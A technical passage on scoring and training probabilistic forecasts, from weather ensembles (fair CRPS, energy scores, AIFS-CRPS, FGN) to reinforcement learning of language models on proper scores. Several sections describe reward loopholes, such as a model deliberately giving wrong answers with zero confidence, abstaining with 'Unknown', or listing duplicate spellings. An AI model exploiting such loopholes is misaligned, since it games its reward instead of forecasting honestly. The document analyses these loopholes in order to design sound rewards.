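| Variance across the quantities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Variogram divided by that variance | No | No | Yes |

They also tried ranking by the energy score. The histogram sloped in nearly the same way for every error, so it could show that something was wrong but not what. The same shape can also mean different things under different rankings. According to *Assessing the calibration of high-dimensional ensemble forecasts using rank histograms* (2013), a U shape under band depth means too little correlation between the quantities, and a hump means too much.

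Poor forecasts can still produce a flat histogram. One older method ranks a member by how many others it equals or exceeds on every quantity. With many quantities, hardly any member exceeds another on all of them, so nearly all the members tie, and breaking the ties at random makes the histogram flat regardless of the forecast's quality. The histogram can also look flat if the evaluator combines seasons with opposite forecast biases, because the errors can cancel.

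Allen and colleagues recommend a test that the evaluator updates as outcomes arrive. Each new rank multiplies a running product by the number of possible ranks times the probability of that rank, as estimated from earlier cases. For the independent rate-cut forecast, once those estimates are accurate, each highest rank multiplies the product by 1.56 and each lowest rank by 0.44. The evaluator can reject calibration at the 5% level as soon as the product reaches 20, without fixing the number of cases in advance as an ordinary test would require.

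### Checks by region, scale and variable

An ensemble can forecast the correct distribution of temperatures at every location but the wrong distribution for the regional average. Suppose temperatures in two towns each have a standard deviation of 1 degree and a correlation of 0.8. Their average then has a standard deviation of 0.95 degrees, but a forecaster who treats the towns as independent gives 0.71. Computing the CRPS separately for each town doesn't detect this error, because the forecast for each town is the same either way.

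*WeatherNext 3* (2026), which describes a neural-network weather model, uses pooled CRPS to check for this. The evaluator replaces the value at each grid point with the average or maximum over a surrounding patch, in both the forecast and the outcome, and then computes the CRPS. Repeating this with patches of different sizes helps show at what distances the dependence is wrong. Pooled CRPS is an example of scoring a transformed outcome.

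Weather centers also publish scorecards that compare two systems by variable, altitude, region and number of days ahead. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) compares a neural network with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in this way. For most variables in the lower and middle atmosphere, the network's scores were 5% to 20% better. In the upper atmosphere, at 100 hPa and above, they could be worse. The network's high-resolution version predicted rain better than the physics-based ensemble for about eight days, but worse toward the end of the 15-day forecast. The network's ensemble was also too wide for some variables outside the tropics, despite its better CRPS.

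The data used as the truth can matter as much as the score. At an altitude of about 1.5 kilometers, the high-resolution network's wind and temperature forecasts looked worse than the low-resolution network's against ECMWF's gridded estimate of the weather, but much better against direct observations.

For these reasons, ECMWF tracks several headline scores agreed with its member states and also publishes supplementary scores. In its 2025 evaluation, ECMWF reported that it led other centers overall for the upper air, but that others had partly taken the lead at the surface. A single average would hide this difference, which matters to people who need surface temperature forecasts.

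### Correcting for a small ensemble

An ensemble's score also depends on its size, and without a correction this rewards the wrong distribution. Suppose an event has probability q, and a model gives K independent answers, each of which is 1 with probability f and 0 otherwise. Let m be the share of ones. The ensemble's CRPS is (m − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The share m averages f and has a variance of f(1 − f)/K, so the expected loss is

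(f − q)² + q(1 − q) + f(1 − f)/K.

The first two terms are the expected Brier loss of reporting f. The third penalizes sampling noise, which the model can reduce by giving less varied answers. Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives the best frequency:

f = (Kq − ½)/(K − 1), or zero if this is negative.

For an event with a probability of 0.3, the best frequency of ones is therefore 0.10 with two samples, 0.28 with 12 and 0.296 with 50. The distortion is greatest for rare events. In an example from ECMWF's *Ensemble verification and extreme events*, with 50 members and an event that happens 1% of the time, the ensemble with the best uncorrected score never forecasts the event.

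As in the energy score example, the bias comes from the pairs that match a member with itself. Their distance is zero, which shrinks the mean distance between members by a factor of (K − 1)/K. The fair CRPS leaves those pairs out:

fair CRPS = (1/K) Σ |xᵢ − y| − [1/(2K(K − 1))] Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

For yes-or-no answers, this correction subtracts m(1 − m)/(K − 1) from the uncorrected score. That term averages f(1 − f)/K, which is the unwanted penalty. The expected loss becomes (f − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when f equals q, here 0.30, for any K of at least two.

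*Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) fits a normal distribution to the ensemble and applies the log score. Without a correction, this score favors ensembles with too much spread, while the uncorrected CRPS favors ensembles with too little. The correction for the log score is exact only if the ensemble members are normally distributed, but the fair CRPS doesn't need that assumption.

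With two members, the fair CRPS is the distance from the outcome to the nearer member, or zero if the outcome lies between them. If one member is exactly right, the other can take any value without changing the score. The low-precision arithmetic common in training makes such cases more likely, so the AIFS-CRPS team used a mixture of 95% fair and 5% uncorrected CRPS. In the example with two samples and a probability of 0.3, this "almost fair" score is best at a frequency of 0.295, so the remaining bias is small.

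The fair score also assumes that members are independent. If a model could coordinate two answers, it could always give one 0 and one 1. The outcome would always match one of them, so the loss would be zero, while independent samples from the true distribution have an expected loss of 0.21.

Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*, found this problem in a neural network that corrects ensembles of temperature forecasts and shares information between members. After training with the fair CRPS on nine members, the network produced a spread about 20% larger than the typical error of the ensemble mean. With three members, the spread was 2.8 times that error. In tests with nine members, the network seemed to improve forecasts of departures from normal temperatures two to six weeks ahead, but with 100 members those forecasts were apparently worse than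 the uncorrected ones. A network that processed each member separately behaved the same at either size.

*WeatherNext 3* reports CRPS without the correction for ensemble size for most of its results, partly because the correction assumes independent members and its ensemble combines several networks in a way that breaks that assumption. It also argues that the finite ensemble's score is the relevant one for users because that ensemble is what they receive. The corrected and uncorrected scores differ little at around 50 members. The difference is larger for eight answers sampled from a language model, so an evaluator has to decide whether to score those answers or the distribution they came from.

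### Learning joint weather from separate scores

A network trained on squared error minimizes its loss by forecasting the average of the possible outcomes. If a storm could hit either of two places, the forecast shows a weak disturbance over both. AIFS-CRPS avoids this by adding random noise inside the network and running it two or four times from the same starting conditions. Each run gives one possible state of the atmosphere six hours later. The loss is the almost fair CRPS at each grid point, averaged over the map. Later in training, the network feeds its own output back in for up to 12 steps, or 72 hours, and the gradients pass through every step. Its forecasts kept realistic detail over 15 days, while those of a similar network trained on squared error became blurred.

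The CRPS at each grid point doesn't score dependence between places, so it's surprising that such training produces coherent maps. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, examined this with a model called FGN, trained on the fair CRPS with two samples. They compared it with GenCast, an earlier model trained on the joint distribution of the weather at the next time step. FGN's average improvements were:

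| What the CRPS measured | Improvement over GenCast |
| --- | --- |
| Single variables at single places | 6.5% |
| Averages over patches | 8.7% |
| Maxima over patches | 7.5% |
| Wind speed, calculated from two wind components | 4.8% |
| Difference in geopotential between two altitudes | 7.8% |

Better marginals would improve all of these scores somewhat, so the gains may not come only from better modeling of dependence. But a model that treated neighboring places as independent would be badly overconfident about averages over patches.

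The likely explanation is how FGN uses randomness. At each time step it draws 32 random numbers and uses them in every layer and at every location. Those 32 numbers produce all the variation in an output of 87 million numbers. Changing one of them might move a storm north, changing the wind, pressure and rain along its path together. Alet and colleagues speculate that with so little randomness, modeling how places depend on each other is the easiest way to get all the marginals right.

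Shared randomness makes forecast variables dependent, but scoring each variable separately with the CRPS doesn't ensure that the dependence is right. Suppose a model of the rate cut draws one random number z, which is equally likely to be positive or negative, and makes the cut late when z is positive. It can get the right probability for size by making the cut large either when z is positive, so that every late cut is large, or when z is negative, so that every late cut is small. The CRPS for timing and the CRPS for size are the same in both cases, so something other than the score has to make the dependence right. In FGN, that is probably the network's structure, which applies the same learned calculations across the map.

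FGN's training wasn't entirely limited to marginals, because its last stages scored chains of up to eight steps, and an error in how places fit together at one step can harm the forecast for a single place at the next. A smaller version without this multi-step training still beat GenCast on almost all measures. Some of FGN's humidity maps contained honeycomb patterns that matched the network's internal grid, perhaps because 32 numbers constrain the output too much. One training run also produced a network whose forecasts sometimes became unstable. The researchers found the problem by checking how variation was divided among short and long wavelengths, and then trained a replacement.

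Cheon studied another source of randomness, dropout, which switches off random parts of the network in each run. Dropout introduced uncertainty mainly in the tropics, but differences between ensemble members grew fastest in the storm tracks of the middle latitudes, where small disturbances also grow fastest in the real atmosphere. The two patterns of growth had a correlation of 0.91, so the learned weather dynamics seem to determine where the ensemble spreads out more than the noise does. Training took only 2.7 days on one graphics processor, and the ensemble had a lower CRPS than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 96% of 570 combinations of variable and lead time.

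### Training directly on joint scores

If marginal scores work this well, joint scores might add little. In July 2026, Lang and colleagues tested this by training the same architecture with three different losses:

- the almost fair CRPS at each grid point
- the fair energy score of the whole map
- a graph energy score, which is the fair energy score of each grid point and its neighbors, plus a tenth of the whole-map energy score

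The researchers trained the three models on weather from 1979 to 2020, using a grid with points about 110 kilometers apart, and tested eight-member ensembles on weather from 2022. Outside the tropics, the models had no noticeable difference in skill. In the tropics, the model trained on the graph energy score did best, and the one trained on the whole-map energy score did somewhat worse than the other two. These results held whether the researchers evaluated the forecasts with the CRPS or with either energy score, so the ranking doesn't just reflect each model doing best on its own loss.

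The tropical results may be weak because the straight-line distance squares the error at each place before adding. If errors outside the tropics are ten times as large, a tropical grid point contributes a tenth as much as one elsewhere to a sum of CRPSs, but only a hundredth as much to the squared distance. A neighborhood score avoids most of this imbalance because nearby places tend to have errors of similar size.

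The researchers then trained smaller models with the twelve losses described earlier and compared the detail in their maps with that in the recorded weather. The CRPS and the whole-map energy score left small-scale variation poorly constrained. Splitting the map into components at different scales and scoring each one constrained this variation substantially better. Scoring the strength of variation at each wavelength also helped substantially, but it worked about as well as splitting the map only after the researchers gave the wavelengths suitable weights. Some losses overcorrected, leaving too little fine detail at short lead times.

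These results only modestly favor local joint scores over a single global one. The models were small, training was short, and each loss covered one variable at a time, so none directly rewarded capturing the dependence between variables such as wind and temperature. Capturing that dependence is closer to the problem of forecasting an event's date and size.

In *EnScale*, Schillinger, Samarin and colleagues (2026) train a model to turn coarse climate simulations into detailed daily maps of temperature, rain, sunlight and wind over Central Europe. The model first generates an 8-by-8 map of each variable, then doubles the resolution four times to reach 128 by 128, using the previous map as input each time. The researchers train each step separately with the energy score. A second version also conditions on the previous day, so that heatwaves and wet spells last for realistic lengths of time.

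This resembles answering a question about timing and then one about size, conditional on the first answer. The chain is exact only if the coarse map contains everything relevant from the original simulation. In Schillinger and colleagues' checks, assuming that it does reduced performance by at most 2%. The whole method needs about a tenth of the computing power of comparable models.

### Training on the cost of decisions

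Raeth and Ludwig train a network to produce samples that lead to low-cost actions. At each training step, the network generates samples, an optimization routine finds the action with the lowest average cost over them, and the loss is that action's cost given the real outcome. The method then calculates how a small change in each sample would have changed the action, which gives a gradient for the network. They combine this gradient with that of the fair energy score.

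For a wind farm that commits to a power output a and then produces P, both as shares of its maximum, the cost in their main test is

−a + 5 · max(a − P, 0)².

A wind farm earns money for the power it commits to deliver and pays a penalty if it produces less. Suppose a storm would stop all the turbines, and otherwise they run at full power. If the network's samples give the storm a probability s, the best commitment is 0.1/s, up to the maximum of 1. With s = 0.2, the farm should commit half its capacity. With s = 0.05, it should commit its full capacity, and raising s slightly doesn't change that. The decision loss therefore has no gradient at s = 0.05, even if the true probability is 0.2, and only the energy score can correct the network's storm probability.

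The decision loss's gradient also vanishes where power output is flat. When that loss had 90% of the weight, the network was effectively learning there from only an energy score with a tenth of its usual weight, which explains why the wind forecasts got slightly worse in the range of steady maximum power. The gains were concentrated in very strong winds, where costs change quickly. The gap between the forecast's implied cost and the operator's actual cost also shrank by 22% in those winds.

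In the frost protection task, frost occurred in about a quarter of cases, so the energy score already trained the network on many examples of it. That is probably why adding the decision loss hardly changed the average cost, although the gap between expected and actual costs shrank by about 15% in one setting. When the decision loss had more than half the weight, some forecasts collapsed to a narrow range around the freezing point. A decision loss therefore seems most useful for rare, expensive outcomes that have little influence on ordinary training, provided that the model already gives them enough probability to affect the action.

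### What carries over to language models

Most of the checks also work well for language model forecasts. Ranks have no units, so an evaluator can combine ranks from questions about months, dollars and votes in one histogram. The fair correction applies to repeated answers from a language model if the model generates each one separately from the same prompt. It doesn't apply if the model lists several scenarios in one reply, because the earlier answers are then part of the model's input and can lead it to spread out the later ones.

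Skill scores require more judgment because some questions, for example one about an unprecedented treaty, have no climatology. The evaluator has to choose another reference, such as the frequency of roughly similar events or a simple model's forecast.

Ensemble copula coupling could also be useful, since language models have been tested more thoroughly on single questions than on joint ones. *Generating ensembles of spatially-coherent in-situ forecasts using flow matching* describes the method, which first corrects each variable's marginal distribution and then arranges the corrected samples in the same rank order as the original ensemble. Suppose a model's three scenarios have a rate cut of 0.25 points after 2 months, 0.5 points after 5 months and 0.75 points after 9 months. If better separate forecasts give 3, 6 and 12 months, and 0.25, 0.5 and 1 point, the evaluator keeps the original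 order and pairs 3 months with 0.25 points, 6 months with 0.5 points and 12 months with 1 point. The method preserves the dependence in the original scenarios, so it can't correct a model that has the link between timing and size backwards.

Weather forecasting's training methods are harder to transfer to language models. Weather models predict the same variables every time, so developers can adjust each variable's weight over many experiments. These weights can matter a lot. AIFS-CRPS performs poorly in the upper atmosphere, and its developers attribute this to the low weight there. A language model is asked new questions about different quantities, and a weight that suits a question about interest rates may not suit one about a war.

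Weather models also have far more data. The 39 years of six-hourly weather used to train AIFS-CRPS contain about 57,000 global maps, although consecutive maps are similar. Turtel and colleagues' language model was trained on 7,076 questions, each with a yes-or-no answer. Learning dependence from marginal scores is therefore riskier for language models. A language model that writes a date and then a size can link them using what it learned from text, but separate rewards for date and size wouldn't correct a wrong link.

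Weather networks and language models differ most in how they learn from the score. Suppose a weather-style network gives two samples for the date of a rate cut, 5 and 9 months, and the cut comes after 3 months. The fair CRPS is 2 months, and its gradient shows that moving the first sample slightly earlier would lower the loss by the same amount. A language model chooses words, so a small change to its weights changes the probability of writing "5" rather than turning "5" into "4.9". Reinforcement learning can train the model by adjusting such probabilities, but someone must first decide how much of the ensemble's score to assign to each answer.

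Reinforcement learning makes decision costs easier to use in one respect, because it needs only the cost and not its gradient. But if every rollout leads to the same action, they all get the same reward, and the model again learns nothing.

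## Experiments that train language models on stated probabilities

When a language model states a probability, each rollout is a complete forecast, so developers don't have to divide an ensemble's score among several answers. Most experiments that train language models to forecast have them state probabilities, usually for yes-or-no questions. Training with proper scores improves forecasts in these experiments, but some routine features of reinforcement learning code can make a proper score improper.

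### Five strictly proper rewards

Turtel and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B five times on the same questions with the same settings, changing only the reward. Two of the rewards were the log and Brier scores. A third, the spherical score, is the probability given to the outcome divided by √(p² + (1 − p)²). The last two belong to the beta family, in which a weight function w determines how much errors cost at each level of probability. For a true probability q and a report p, the expected extra loss is

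∫ |t − q| w(t) dt,

where t runs over the levels between q and p. A constant w gives a multiple of the Brier score. The Beta(2,8) reward puts most of its weight on low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) puts most of it near 0.5.

All five rewards are strictly proper, but they penalize the same error very differently. Under Beta(8,8), the penalty is 0.015 for reporting 0.55 when the true probability is 0.45, but only 0.00005, about 300 times less, for reporting 0.15 when the true probability is 0.05. Under the Brier score, the penalty is 0.01 for both errors.

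Turtel and colleagues tested the models on 965 new questions, with five forecasts per question. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, with forecasts grouped into ten bins. The ranking score is the chance that the model gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't.

| Reward | Brier loss | Log loss | Calibration error | Ranking score | Tokens per answer |
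| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | 0.186 | 0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |

Training with any of the rewards improved on the untrained model. For comparison, a forecaster who always said 28.5%, the share of test events that happened, would have a Brier loss of 0.204. Beta(8,8) did worst, probably because only 27% of the training events happened. Many forecasts should therefore be low, and this reward hardly distinguishes good forecasts from bad ones at low probabilities.

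The differences among the other four rewards are too small to rank them. Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier runs with three random seeds each, and the Brier-trained models' Brier losses ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682. That range is wider than the gap between the best and worst of the four rewards in the main comparison. Over the three seeds, the log-trained models had a slightly lower average Brier loss than the Brier-trained models (0.1651 compared with 0.1662) and the same average ranking score. The log-trained models were again better calibrated on average (an error of 0.043 compared with 0.066), although the worst of them was less well calibrated than the best Brier-trained model.

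The other three rewards had only one run each. The runs also used unequal amounts of computation, because the models learned to write answers of very different lengths. All the runs used the same training settings, so some rewards might do better with different ones.

### Bias, information and noise

Models with similar scores can still make different kinds of errors. Turtel and colleagues fitted a statistical model that divides the improvement in the Brier score into three parts. Bias is a tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low overall. Information is variation in the forecasts that tracks what will happen, and noise is variation that doesn't. The analysis goes further than the weather forecasters' split into reliability and resolution by separating systematic errors from random ones. Each figure below is a percentage of the untrained model's estimated Brier loss:

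| Reward | Gain from less bias | Gain from more information | Gain from less noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

Less bias was the largest source of improvement for every reward, though by only a small margin for Beta(8,8). The trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained model, so a large part of what they learned may be that most events in such questions don't happen.

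Across the three seeds, the Brier-trained models consistently had more information, while the log-trained models had less noise and less bias. Noise matters less when several forecasts can be combined. Taking the median of five forecasts lowered the Brier-trained model's loss from 0.1648 to 0.1610 and the log-trained model's from 0.1653 to 0.1627.

### Dividing by the spread of the group

The usual version of GRPO also divides each rollout's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This keeps updates similar in size from one question to the next. But all the rollouts in a group are scored against the same outcome, and their rewards may vary more after one outcome than after another. Dividing by the standard deviation then changes how much weight each outcome gets.

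The group of four rollouts that illustrated GRPO earlier shows the effect. With the Brier reward, the standard deviation of their rewards is 0.127 if the event happens and 0.190 if it doesn't. These are the average advantages over many questions of which 70% come true:

| Forecast | After subtracting the mean | After also dividing by the standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | −0.055 | −0.61 |
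| 0.5 | −0.005 | −0.14 |
| 0.7 | +0.035 | +0.36 |
| 0.8 | +0.025 | +0.39 |

Without the division, the correct forecast of 0.7 has the highest average advantage. With it, 0.8 does.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, derive a general formula for this shift. Let q(k) be the true probability of outcome k, and let σ(k) be the standard deviation of the rollouts' rewards when k occurs. In large groups, the update pushes the model toward a forecast proportional to q(k)/σ(k) instead of q(k). Suppose an event has a probability of 0.7, and the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1 if it happens and 0.2 if it doesn't. The target is then

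(0.7/0.1) / (0.7/0.1 + 0.3/0.2) = 7/8.5 = 0.82.

These spreads are realistic. Under the Brier score, they occur if the forecasts average about 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.15.

The target also moves as the model learns. If the forecasts lie close together around an average m, the standard deviations after "yes" and "no" are in the ratio (1 − m) to m under any smooth proper score. For a true probability of 0.7, the target is 0.84 when the forecasts average 0.7, and 0.92 when they average 0.84. The target stays above the average until both reach 1. Dividing by the standard deviation in effect turns the proper score into the linear rule from the die example, under which forecasters do best by rounding their belief to 0 or 1.

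This fits a 2025 result by Michael Bereket and Jure Leskovec, who, according to Ye and colleagues, showed that the division can make models overconfident about yes-or-no outcomes. With more outcomes, the division can also flatten a forecast or move probability from one outcome to another. Subtracting the mean doesn't cause these problems, because it leaves the direction of the expected update unchanged and, in a group of 16 rollouts, multiplies its size by 15/16.

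Ye and colleagues tested the effect by training GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model, to search a dated news archive and forecast events from the prediction market Polymarket. They ran the training with and without the division, under both Brier and log rewards. The Brier loss here covers all the options in a question, so it can reach 2:

| Reward | Divided by standard deviation? | Brier loss | Log loss | Invalid answers out of 3,188 |
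| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | 2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | 1.515 | 3 |
| Log | Yes | 0.779 | 2.127 | 10 |
| Log | No | 0.687 | 1.542 | 13 |

The untrained model's Brier loss was 0.731, so training with the division made the forecasts worse than no training. Under the log reward, they were even worse than giving every option the same probability, which has a loss of 0.771. Invalid answers don't explain the damage, because the difference remained when Ye and colleagues compared only questions that both models had answered validly. Most of the damage was overconfidence. The models' top answers were correct about equally often with and without the division, so a benchmark that measures only accuracy would not detect the problem.

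The formula assumes large groups in which every rollout has seen the same evidence. In the experiment, each rollout ran its own searches, so the results support the theory but don't test the exact formula. The confidence intervals also reflect variation between questions, not between training runs. Still, the division was about equally harmful under both rewards, and it is easy to remove. Turtel and colleagues' five runs didn't use the division.

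A longer run without the division lowered the Brier loss from 0.731 to 0.626. To find out why, Ye and colleagues gave the trained and untrained models the same articles. The trained model's loss was about 0.06 lower, whichever model had collected the articles. Articles collected by the trained model lowered the loss of four models that read them by only 0.011 to 0.016. Training on a proper score therefore improved the model's probabilities much more than its ability to find useful articles.

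That run also used each event several times, with 3,965 forecasts of 1,028 events made on different dates before each event resolved. A comparison model trained on one date per event reached a loss of 0.668. Forecasts of the same event can properly be scored against the same outcome, even though they depend on different information. But they contain less evidence than the same number of forecasts of separate events would.

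### Probability floors and invalid answers

A developer who trains on the log score has to cap the loss, because an infinite loss would make an update impossible. Turtel and colleagues clipped every forecast to the range from 0.001 to 0.999 before scoring it, which limits the log loss to 6.9. The score remains proper for yes-or-no events. Someone who believes the probability is 0.0005 gets the same score for reporting 0.0005 or zero, and no other report does better. Turtel and colleagues note that the cap weakens the penalty for extreme overconfidence.

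Ye and colleagues instead applied a floor of 0.001 to the probability of whichever outcome occurred, and they prove that this makes the log score improper. If an outcome has a true probability below 0.001, a forecaster who reports zero for it gets the same score if it occurs, and can give the spare probability to other outcomes. With two outcomes, this raises the expected score by less than 0.001.

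But the gain can be substantial in a large joint table. Suppose ten yes-or-no events have 1,024 equally likely combinations. Each combination has a probability of 0.00098, which is below the floor, so an honest forecaster always has a loss of 6.91. A forecaster who assigns zero probability to 656 of the combinations and spreads the probability evenly over the other 368 has an expected loss of 6.55. A developer can avoid this by having the model state a chain of conditional probabilities and applying the floor to each one. In this example, the conditional probabilities are all 0.5, far above the floor.

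Answers that the scoring program can't read also need a reward, which should be no higher than the reward for the worst valid forecast. Turtel and colleagues set the loss for an invalid answer at 1 under the Brier and beta rewards and at 8 under the log reward. Ye and colleagues gave unusable answers the worst possible score, plus a penalty for formatting errors. They proved that such a penalty doesn't change which forecasts are best, as long as the model can state them in a valid format. The penalty can still change individual updates, because a rollout with a good forecast and a formatting error may get a negative advantage.

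A penalty for moving too far from the original model is another common addition to the reward. Turtel and colleagues left it out because it trades forecast quality for similarity to that model. For example, if the original model is overconfident, the penalty makes training less likely to correct the overconfidence fully.

### Rewarding one guess with one probability

A yes-or-no question fixes the event in advance, but in an open question, such as who will become Ukraine's next prime minister, the model chooses which event its probability refers to. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenForecaster, a model trained on about 52,000 open questions that other language models wrote from news articles. OpenForecaster gives its best guess and a probability c that the guess is right. The Brier part of its reward is 1 − (1 − c)² for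 a right guess and −c² for a wrong one.

If the guess has a true chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p(2c − c²) − (1 − p)c² = 2pc − c² = p² − (p − c)².

The best report is c = p, which earns p². Since p² grows with p, the model also earns the most by naming the most likely answer.

However, this reward gives little incentive to try hard questions. A guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.01, barely more than the zero reward for answering "Unknown" with a probability of zero. Chandak and colleagues found that a model trained on this reward answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. They then added 1 to the reward for a right guess, which raises the expected reward to p + p² without changing the best probability to report. The expected reward for the 10% guess rose to 0.11, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. On their validation questions,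 training with the combined reward improved accuracy and matched the Brier score achieved by training with the Brier reward. Rewarding accuracy alone produced severe overconfidence.

The ordinary Brier score would be worse still for open questions. Its expected loss, p(1 − p), is zero for an answer that is certainly wrong, so a model can get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) observed this in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* when they trained small models on mathematics and reading questions. Training with the Brier or log score alone reduced the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open-weight model, to nearly zero on every dataset.

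Tan and colleagues also worked out how much weight the Brier loss can safely have. If a right answer earns 1 and the Brier loss has weight k, the expected reward for an honest report is p − kp(1 − p). With k = 1, this is p², as in Chandak and colleagues' Brier reward. With k = 2, it is p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 0.5, so the model scores better by deliberately giving a wrong answer. To keep the expected reward from falling as p rises from zero, k must be at most 1.

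In their experiments, the effect of a weight of 2 on accuracy varied by dataset. On reading questions with some of the source texts removed, a model rewarded only for right answers got 21% of the hard questions and 63% of the easy ones right, while the model trained with a weight of 2 got 10% and 53%. On one mathematics dataset accuracy fell to nearly zero, and on another it hardly changed. A weight of 1 kept accuracy close to that of the comparison model in most of the tests. These questions had known answers, but the same incentive exists whenever a forecaster chooses which event to give a probability for.

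Even with a safe weight, the reward ignores the alternatives to the model's guess. If three candidates have chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, naming the first earns 0.25 on average, whether or not the model knows anything about the other two. Ye and colleagues' results suggest that this matters. After they trained GLM-4.5-Air with Chandak and colleagues' method, its top answer on the Polymarket questions was right slightly more often (42.8%, up from 41.6%), but its Brier loss rose from 0.731 to 0.765. To calculate that loss, they had to divide the leftover probability equally among the other options, about seven per event. The trained model also searched less, so the missing alternatives may not be the only cause of the higher loss.

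### Rewarding several answers

A model can instead list several answers with a probability for each. If the evaluator treats unlisted answers as having zero probability, the multi-answer version of the same Brier reward is

2p_y − Σ pₖ²,

where p_y is the probability given to the right answer, or zero if it isn't on the list, and the sum covers every listed answer. An honest list earns the sum of the squared true probabilities on average. For the three candidates, that is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, compared with 0.25 for naming only the first. Chandak and colleagues say that a forecaster should ideally report every guess with a nonzero probability, but they left this for future work.

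Asking for several answers is a much older idea than language models. Tan and colleagues cite a 1966 paper by Emir Shuford and two co-authors, in which a respondent gives several options with probabilities and earns a fixed bonus if the right one is among them. Using such a bonus in training would require limiting the length of the list. Otherwise, a model could list a thousand names, each with a probability of zero, and collect the bonus whenever one was right.

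The evaluator also has to merge answers that mean the same thing. Suppose a candidate has a true chance of 0.6, and the model lists the name in two spellings with a probability of 0.6 each. If the evaluator counts both as right, the expected reward is 0.72 instead of 0.36. Requiring the probabilities to sum to at most 1 only reduces the gain, because two spellings with 0.5 each would still earn an expected 0.70.

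A list can also serve as a joint forecast if each answer is a complete scenario, such as "late and large". For the rate cut, an honest list of all four combinations earns an average reward of 0.34, and the independent table earns 0.25. Their Brier losses differ by the same 0.09. With many quantities, though, each scenario has a small probability, and adding it to an honest list raises the expected reward by only the square of that probability. For a scenario with a true probability of 0.01, the increase is 0.0001.

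### Scoring a number without its uncertainty

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes new forecasting questions every day and trains models on the outcomes a day later. The training questions are all yes-or-no. Valid answers receive a Brier reward, and invalid answers receive the worst possible score. Han and colleagues trained three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters for eight days, and accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved. The models could look up prediction market odds, so they may have learned partly to find and use those odds.

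The system discards any question whose outcome it can't find on schedule. Over five days, it discarded about 36% of questions, some of which involved postponed or canceled events. If postponement is more likely for some outcomes than for others, discarding those questions biases the training data, as dropping open questions does.

Han and colleagues also run a separate daily benchmark that includes numerical questions, such as the price of hogs on a given day. The model gives a single number v̂, and its score, where higher is better, is

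max(0, 1 − ((v̂ − v)/(3σ))²).

Here v is the true value and σ is the standard deviation of eight consecutive values, the last of which is v. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to 3σ to prevent division by zero.) The score does not account for uncertainty. Suppose a price has been 100 for seven days and is equally likely to be 90 or 110 on the eighth, so that 3σ is about 10.6 in either case. Answering 90 scores 0.5 on average, while answering 100, the mean, scores only 0.11, so a model that knows both possible prices can score no higher than one that knows only that 90 is possible.

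The calculation of σ includes the outcome, so the scale also depends on it. If a price has been constant for seven days and then jumps, a forecast of no change scores 0.11 whether the jump is 1 or 1,000. This score is acceptable for a rough comparison of single-number forecasts. As a training reward, it would teach a model to pick one likely value and leave out the others. The CRPS would reward the model for stating the whole distribution.

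All three trained models improved on the benchmark as a whole, which suggests that training on yes-or-no questions can help with other formats. Chandak and colleagues found less transfer. Training on 20,000 yes-or-no questions barely improved their model's score on open questions (from −0.009 to 0.004, where higher is better), while training on 20,000 open questions raised it to 0.086. Training only on open questions didn't improve forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus either. Training on a mixture of both gave the best overall results.

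### What follows for date, size and dependence

None of these experiments rewarded a joint forecast, so their lessons for a reward that adds up scores for date, size and dependence are inferences. The clearest is that developers shouldn't divide the total by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that in the rate-cut example the total reward has a standard deviation of 0.1 across rollouts after an early cut and 0.2 after a late one, because of differences in the timing forecasts. By Ye and colleagues' formula, early outcomes then get twice the weight of late ones:

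| | Small cut | Large cut | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Late | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Total | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1 |

The target for a small cut has moved from 0.5 to 0.6, although only the timing forecasts caused the difference in spread. The chance that a late cut is large is still 0.8. In this case, a model that states size conditional on timing would therefore still relate the two correctly, while a separate forecast of size would be wrong.

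The division can also exaggerate the dependence. Suppose the true probability that timing and size match is 0.8. If the rollouts agree on the totals for timing and size but their probabilities of a match differ slightly around 0.8, the division raises the target for that probability to 0.94. Dividing each part of the reward by its own standard deviation would still distort each part separately. Developers who want to balance the parts should use fixed scales chosen before training.

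Without suitable scales, variation in the timing reward may obscure the reward for dependence. Suppose the two rewards vary independently across rollouts, with standard deviations of 0.10 for timing and 0.01 for dependence. Dependence then accounts for only 1% of the variance in the total reward. The expected update still points in the right direction, but a rollout that describes the dependence better will often get a negative advantage because its timing forecast scored badly by chance. Many more questions are needed to average out this noise.

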